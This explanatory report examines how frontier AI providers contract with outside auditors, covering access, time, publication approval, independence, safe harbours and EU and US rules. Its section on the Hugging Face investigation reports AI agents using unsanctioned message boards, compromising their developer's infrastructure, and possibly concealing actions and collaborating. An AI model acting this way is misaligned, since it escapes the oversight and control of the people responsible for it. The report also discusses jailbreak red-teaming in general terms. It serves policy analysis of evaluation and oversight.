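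Another excerpt makes all of the tester's work product confidential, along with the contract's terms. A third ends most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those covering trade secrets. By then, most customers will probably be using a newer model.

According to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators who independently test the released model may publish without approval. Auditors who found a jailbreak before release could in principle avoid the approval rule by repeating the attack afterwards from an ordinary account. Their contract might still treat the attack itself as confidential, so it would help to settle that point before signing.

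OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. But the published contract excerpts don't limit OpenAI to those two grounds, set a deadline for its response, or include a termination clause.

If providers must approve audit results before publication, the public can get a misleading picture even if providers never change a word. Suppose 20 audits produce ten passes and ten breaks, and providers approve every pass but only half of the breaks. The public would see ten passes and five breaks, a pass rate of 67% instead of 50%. These numbers are hypothetical, and the reports OpenAI lists show that it does approve real evaluations.

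In October 2026, OpenAI told Reuters that it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. These terms are clearly better than the 2025 wording, provided the signed contracts match them.

A provider can also check the facts without controlling the conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. After the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. METR designed the exercise to recur at intervals, independently of product launches, so a company's release date puts less pressure on what METR writes.

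### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They weren't testing whether outsiders could defeat OpenAI's safeguards, so the investigation wasn't a robustness audit, but its terms are worth studying because OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe them in outline. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains what they could and couldn't do.

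On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order?
4. How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the benchmark they were working on contribute to the behaviour?

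OpenAI asked for the seventh question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards had worked and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigators had no mandate to examine either.

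METR had recently set out what investigators of such incidents should get (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The table compares those requests with what Wijk and colleagues received.

| METR's request | What the investigators received |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part, but not the main model |
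| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None, because training was out of scope |

OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it also meant that nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same thing again.

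The original plan allowed two days on site. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in a draft that their data were incomplete. OpenAI then invited them back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits substantially deepened their understanding. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have had to rely on the much smaller first sample. A contract should let the auditors decide how the provider selects the data, or at least require the provider to disclose its method.

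Quotas caused less trouble because OpenAI kept raising them. The investigators used AI agents to read the transcripts, and the limit on the agents' use rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million, then 400 million. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the outline of the terms. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Other auditors should include such a statement, since it reveals none of the provider's secrets.

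OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They admit in a footnote that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Better contract wording wouldn't have removed this pressure, because an auditor who can work only by invitation has a reason to be agreeable. That reason would be weaker if the law required companies to admit auditors.

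### The October dismissals

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired him and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

In an account reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak writes that OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its agents reason. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In an open letter, the three researchers urged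 OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI disputes this. In a statement of 9 October, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it blamed violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It also agreed with the letter on the need to preserve monitoring, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no more specific reason. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes an earlier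 Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. According to that report, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, and OpenAI claimed that the misconduct went further than that.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Either way, an employee who answers auditors' questions may be risking their job, and one who is unsure of the rules will say less. The contract could list what named employees may share, authorise it in advance, and require both sides to record their exchanges. Employees would then know what they were allowed to say, and the company could identify the exact breach if there was one.

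### The September pledge and the November agreements

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table summarises the announcements, and thezvi quotes large parts of them.

| Assessor | Subject | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports, with redactions |
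| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results and safety documents | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
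| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's analysis software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

METR has also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, though the two sides haven't settled its scope. Transluce and OpenAI intend a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models.

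None of the four assessments is an audit of robustness against outside attackers. OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Even if all four reports were favorable, customers would have little new evidence about whether an outsider could jailbreak the model they use.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone would notice such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

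This wording is good, but Apollo would struggle to enforce it. A provider that dislikes a finding can usually point to something confidential in the evidence, and outsiders can't easily prove the motive. The right to explain the effect of each cut is therefore more useful than the ban on cuts made in bad faith.

OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names.

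Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of gossip or an employee's honest mistake. It would do little harm to a robustness audit, because an auditor who hears that a filter fails in Portuguese can attack it in Portuguese and publish the result. The rule is more restrictive when the information concerns a past decision, such as whether managers knew of the weakness before launch, because the auditor can't establish that with a test.

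Critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wants to walk back quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

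OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, wrote that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

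The critics are right that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Employees don't normally need permission to talk to one another, and they can read Slack. OpenAI has explained why the four agreements differ, but not why all of them fall short. The agreements are still a real advance on earlier practice. Six people with four months, training data and unreleased versions of models can do far more than three people could in six days. Mowshowitz also welcomes the work but insists that it doesn't fulfil the promise. He points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

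### Anthropic's terms for METR and Faculty

Anthropic had already agreed to broader access. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees were working on its premises. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The exceptions include customer data, legally privileged conversations and model architecture, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when they matter enough.

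METR may publish its analysis of risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks the redactions are excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Fixed categories are safer than a general right to protect confidential information, because the provider has to agree to them before it knows what the auditors will find.

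The arrangement also addresses the fear that auditors will carry secrets to a rival. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators had discussed having employees watch the auditors, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer could make staff less candid, and exclusivity would be expensive for a small organisation. METR instead keeps the team's work from other METR staff, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

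Anthropic offers some evaluators more freedom than others. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they got to know its systems.

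That exception could matter for Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work is closer to a robustness audit than the work under any of OpenAI's November agreements, because it includes red-teaming Anthropic's models. When Anthropic announced the arrangement, they were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, Anthropic will be able to block a report that its models failed.

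### Who pays the auditors?

Anthropic and Accenture, which owns Faculty, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. It cites urgency as its justification and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions: an evaluator shouldn't be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant commercial business with them, or accept payment or rewards that depend on its findings.

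Accenture appears to fail the condition on commercial business. As Tom's Guide points out, Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. An Accenture manager who depends on that partnership has a reason to dislike a harsh report from Faculty. This doesn't show that Faculty would soften its report. A large firm can also station people inside a provider for years, which few non-profits can afford. But readers would have to discount a favourable verdict because of the relationship, and they wouldn't have to if the auditor had a separate owner or a separate source of money.

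The condition on payment is the easiest to meet. OpenAI's published terms already promise that no payment depends on the results. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, and some decline. An auditor paid a fixed fee may still worry about losing repeat business. If an auditor earns $2 million per audit and hopes for five more from the same provider, a harsh report puts $10 million at risk, even though that risk isn't written in the contract. A pooled fund that chose the auditors would remove much of that pressure.

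Refusing payment doesn't remove every doubt about an assessor's independence either. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was unpaid, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text. The Information, as quoted by thezvi, reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but an assessor ought to disclose in its reports that a client has tried to buy it.

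### Researchers without a contract

Anyone with an account can attack a chatbot, but the provider's terms of service may forbid it. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited such research. A researcher who broke the rules could lose their account or face a lawsuit. Companies may have changed their terms since then.

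Midjourney banned several of the artist Reid Southen's accounts while he tested whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted film characters, according to Exame's *Pesquisadores afirmam que gigantes da IA impedem avaliações independentes de seus algoritmos*. A ban can also disrupt a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account.

The threat of account bans limits what the public learns about robustness. Independent researchers attack the version customers use, and because they have no contract, no provider reviews their drafts. A break they find counts as much as one from a paid auditor. But the rules hold back honest testers more than attackers, because someone who stops after 50 attempts for fear of a ban will probably miss jailbreaks that a criminal with many disposable accounts would find.

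Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people for good-faith research that follows established rules for reporting vulnerabilities. In the United States, the main legal risks come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, and a section of copyright law that bans breaking digital locks. Under a technical safe harbour, the company also promises not to suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Both commitments would cover research into any output that the terms of service forbid, whereas many existing protections cover only traditional security flaws, such as those that let an attacker into somebody else's account.

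Some companies had already offered researchers partial protection. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if researchers reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta and Anthropic reserved the sole right to decide whether a security researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises give little reassurance to someone about to publish results that embarrass the company.

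One objection to safe harbours is that criminals would claim to be researchers. The legal safe harbour deals with this reasonably well, because researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards and anyone who had broken the law or the reporting rules would lose protection. The problem is harder for the technical safe harbour, because a provider that sees an account asking for help with a nerve agent has to decide within minutes whether to block it, before any published research could justify the request. Longpre and colleagues accept that some cases may need review in advance, or at least a fair appeal after a suspension, and they suggest involving independent third parties.

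Advance registration seems the most workable answer for weapons-related tests, although it brings back some of the problems of a contract. In their 2024 open letter, described by Exame, the researchers complained that the companies' existing access programmes encouraged favouritism because the companies picked their own evaluators. An outside body should therefore decide who may register, and the provider should leave those accounts open and record what they do.

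## What do laws and standards require?

A provider can give its auditors worse terms next year than this year unless a law or standard sets a minimum. The EU has the most detailed rules on outside testing. In the United States, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) counted only one AI law that required third-party audits in July 2026, Illinois's SB 315. The table compares four instruments on the same five questions. The last one, the AI Assurance Levels, is a voluntary scale that researchers proposed in January 2026.

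| Instrument | Who is covered | Access | Time | Attacking effort | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' most advanced models, with two exceptions | "Adequate", with a helpful-only model and internals where appropriate | Enough for the method; 20 business days given as an example | State-of-the-art techniques, including jailbreaks; no set budget | The provider chooses the evaluators and reports their access to the EU's AI Office |
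| The European Commission's own evaluations | General-purpose models the Commission has grounds to examine | Up to everything the provider's employees have | No minimum | No minimum | The Commission, which appoints the experts and can dismiss them |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers above a $500 million threshold | All necessary materials | Every year from 2028 | The auditor's task is to check compliance | The act has rules on competence and conflicts of interest |
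| AI Assurance Levels | Companies that volunteer | More at each level | Periodic reviews plus continuous monitoring | Auditors choose the methods | A proposed oversight body |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to test them with attacks and document the results, but it leaves open whether the provider's own staff or outsiders do the testing. The duty to bring in outsiders comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers can sign as a way of complying with the Act. That duty stayed in the code despite earlier discussions about removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* was written with only about 5 to 15 providers in mind, according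 to the independent experts who led its drafting.

The difference between the Act and the Code could matter in a dispute. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the Act itself requires outside testing of very capable models. But a provider that hasn't signed the Code could argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

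Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate a new model for systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with chemical weapons or major cyberattacks. The evaluations must cover how well the safeguards hold up under "adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. How deep this testing goes depends on how much the provider relies on the safeguards in deciding to release the model. For example, a weapons filter needs little testing if the model is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, but a lot if the filter is the only thing stopping a capable model from helping.

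The evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, which the Code defines as those at the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Given the results on adaptive attacks, it would be hard to argue that a static list of old jailbreaks meets that definition.

The Code allows for broad access but is vague about what a provider must give. Evaluators should get adequate access to the model, along with relevant information, computing power and engineering support. Access may include activations, gradients, the model's written reasoning and a helpful-only version "as appropriate". A provider could read that phrase to mean that an auditor testing for jailbreaks needs a helpful-only model but no gradients, which might be reasonable, but it could also use the phrase to refuse both.

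The 20 business days are also open to argument. The duty is to give evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what suits most risks and methods. A provider can therefore argue for less time when the method is familiar, and an auditor who has to build new tools can argue for more. In 2025, after the Code came out, Apollo Research and the UK institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week. This shows that access can easily fall short of the Code's example, but it is a poor test of the rule because the Commission couldn't yet enforce the Act's duties on these models.

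The Code also doesn't set a budget for attackers who try to get past safeguards, though it sets one for attackers who try to steal the model. Providers must protect the weights against a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, among other attackers. Three months of full-time work by ten people is about 5,000 hours, roughly eight times what a team of four auditors can do in four weeks.

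For misuse, the Code only requires evaluators to be as skilled at drawing out a model's capabilities as the relevant "misuse actors". The provider helps decide who those actors are when it writes its risk scenarios. If it assumes a lone amateur, a small test is enough to comply, even though an amateur could copy a jailbreak from someone more skilled.

### The two exceptions

A provider can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, must not score higher on the relevant benchmarks (apart from minor gains that add no material risk), and must have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

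The comparison model may be one that was already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, even if no outsider had tested it. The provider must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Today's flagship models are unlikely to qualify by comparison with such a model, because they are far more capable than those of mid-2025, but a small, cheap model might.

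This exception suits capabilities better than robustness. Benchmarks can show fairly well whether a model has become better at biology. But if a provider retrains its filter and the new one misses requests in one language, nobody will know until someone attacks in that language, so the change may pass as having no *known* effect on the risk. A short outside retest after every substantial change to the filters would be a better rule for safeguards than a full exemption.

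The other exception covers a provider that can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It may go ahead without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is understandable in a field with only a few dozen evaluation organisations, but it gives providers little reason to help the field grow.

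### After release, and who sees the results

The Code's post-release rules are stronger in some respects. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They may not train on the evaluators' prompts without permission. If evaluators follow certain rules, signatories also may not sue them or block their accounts for publishing their findings.

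A provider's disclosure procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after the provider learns of a finding, except in rare cases, such as when publishing the finding would itself increase the danger. Six weeks is a long wait for a customer who relies on the model, but it is far better than an approval clause with no deadline. The limit applies only to evaluators whom the provider has accepted under its own published criteria, so it doesn't protect a researcher with an ordinary account.

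Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a report that describes the access and resources the outside evaluators had, or has the evaluators send that information. The regulator can therefore find out whether a null result came from one week or two months of work, but customers may have to rely on what the provider tells them.

The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These help officials understand the test but can't confirm a null result. If 1% of the recorded failures were really successes, five samples would have only about a 5% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it should do so when assessing a robustness claim.

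Checks on the evaluators are less thorough. Evaluators need relevant expertise, adequate security and an agreement to protect confidential information. The provider may rely on an evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff, which is a weak check on a small firm that wants the contract. The AI Office has held a workshop on this problem and published the European Commission's report *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office has also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations.

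### When the Commission tests a model itself

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to test models itself. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model when the information a provider has supplied isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

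The access rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) go further than those in almost any voluntary agreement. The European Commission may request weights, source code, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal the tests. It can also specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, so an ordinary rate limit needn't slow an automated attack.

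When the Commission checks whether an expert is independent, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, along with contracts with the provider or any competitor over at least the previous 12 months. This addresses the fear that auditors will be lenient with a future client. It could also count against many of the people who know these systems best, because they gained that knowledge under contract. The regulation requires the Commission only to weigh such ties, so it can still appoint these experts.

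Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's rules on access and experts sets a minimum length or attacking effort for testing. They mention a time limit only for the provider to grant access. This gap is less worrying than it would be in a contract, because the Commission can ask for more when its testers run out of time. A staff shortage may limit the Commission more than the law does. The experts who led the Code's drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and complained that the Commission's hiring rules made it hard to compete for talent.

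The Commission has started by requesting information from AI providers. The first formal requests went out on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned outside evaluations. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, and Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission could next evaluate a model under Article 92, according to Mondaq.

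### Illinois and the rest of the United States

The audit duty in Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act applies to large frontier developers, meaning those above a $500 million threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that they must hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

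According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit checks compliance with the act's requirements for a company's safety framework, the document in which the company explains how it handles catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework has to address third-party evaluations. If a company promises in its framework to have outsiders red-team every major model, an auditor can read the contract and the testers' report and confirm that the company kept its promise, even if the testers had only one afternoon and a list of old jailbreaks.

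The audit is still useful, because it can catch a provider that never ran the promised test. It would be much more useful for robustness if the framework were specific. For example, if a provider promised four weeks of adaptive attacks by experts on the version customers will use, the auditor could check every part of that promise. But the act gives providers a reason to keep their promises vague, since an auditor can't easily catch anyone breaking a vague one.

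Auditors get all the materials they need, subject to the developer's security and confidentiality rules. A compliance audit might mostly need documents. An auditor who wanted a helpful-only model would have to argue that they needed it to check the framework.

The act also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper points out that oversight is weakened because no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General, who alone enforces the act, might therefore have to use other legal powers to find out what a heavily redacted report leaves out.

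California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, but as of July 2026 neither state required independent audits. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have created a public register of AI auditors. Neither bill would have required developers to undergo an audit. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper lists among the efforts where independent audits are under consideration.

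The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a signatory would break no law by choosing a weak auditor or by giving a good one only three days. Customers can learn more from the contracts the companies have since signed.

### Voluntary standards

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions on access, independence and transparency for outside evaluations. The forum's members can cite it when a provider offers worse terms, which is easier than each small organisation negotiating alone. But a provider can still refuse these conditions and look for an evaluator who asks for less.

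The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out shared, voluntary practices for third-party evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. The scale covers whole companies as well as their models.

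| Level | What auditors see | What they can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company supplies | Mainly how a particular system behaves | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's statements | More about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
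| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | At AAL-4, that the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

These assurance levels mainly grade how much the auditor has to take on trust. They are easy to confuse with Charnock and colleagues' access levels, AL1 to AL3, which grade what an evaluator may see and do with a model. Even an AAL-4 audit could wrongly pass a model on robustness, because an honest provider's model can have a weakness that nobody has found. A reader would still need to know how hard the auditors attacked the model.

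The paper also has the most developed proposal for overseeing auditors. It recommends accrediting them and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation, modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for instance after a provider replaced the tested filter. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more audits, but the proposed oversight would also constrain those organisations.

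### Should the rules set fixed minimums?

The main reason for a fixed minimum is that a word like "adequate" lets whoever interprets it decide what is enough, and before a launch that is usually the provider. A regulator can count 20 days much more easily than it can prove that 12 were inadequate. A common minimum also protects careful companies. If one provider delays its launch by four weeks for an audit and its rival allows only one, the careful provider loses three weeks of sales. Requiring four weeks from both removes that disadvantage. Regulators in other fields already set such numbers, including the 12 weeks of attacks that selected banks must undergo and the point thresholds of the Common Criteria.

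One worry is that a 20-day minimum would become the maximum. Providers' lawyers would write 20 days into every contract, and an auditor who needed 30 would have to justify the extra 10. The private testers of GPT-5.6 had about five weeks, so a rule like this could have shortened their access by a week. Providers could also restrict whatever the rule doesn't cover. An audit with only two testers and a low rate limit would be weak even if it lasted the required four weeks.

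Attack methods also change faster than rules. A minimum number of queries soon becomes a weak requirement, because a program can use them up over a weekend. A minimum number of human hours may become wasteful as automated attackers improve. In the UK institute's biology tests, one system took minutes to break and another, released six months later, took hours. The experts behind the EU Code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases, which is too slow to keep detailed rules about attacks up to date.

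Standards bodies and companies have mostly chosen flexibility. NIST plans a general framework for a standard on AI testing and expects to avoid specific prescriptions because the methods are changing so much. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes "fit-for-purpose" assessments that companies use "where appropriate". Flexibility about methods is sensible, but under the Forum's approach the companies being tested would also decide when a test is appropriate.

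A minimum standard for outside audits would require a manageable number of auditors, which weakens the objection that there are too few. Suppose 15 providers each release four models a year that need an outside audit, and each audit takes four people four weeks. That is 960 person-weeks, or about 21 full-time people at 46 working weeks a year. A separate team for each of the four systemic risks that the EU Code specifies would raise this to just over 80. Skilled attackers are scarce, though, so a minimum might have to start with the most dangerous models.

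The case against fixed numbers is therefore convincing for attack methods but much weaker for time. Many outside evaluators have had a week or less with a model, so even if 20 business days became the maximum, most of them would get more time. Rules could require at least 20 business days for major releases unless the provider publishes a reason for allowing less, and keep the Code's flexible duty to use state-of-the-art attacks. To keep the minimum from becoming a maximum, the rules should require the auditor to state in the report whether the time was enough, and bar the provider from removing that statement.
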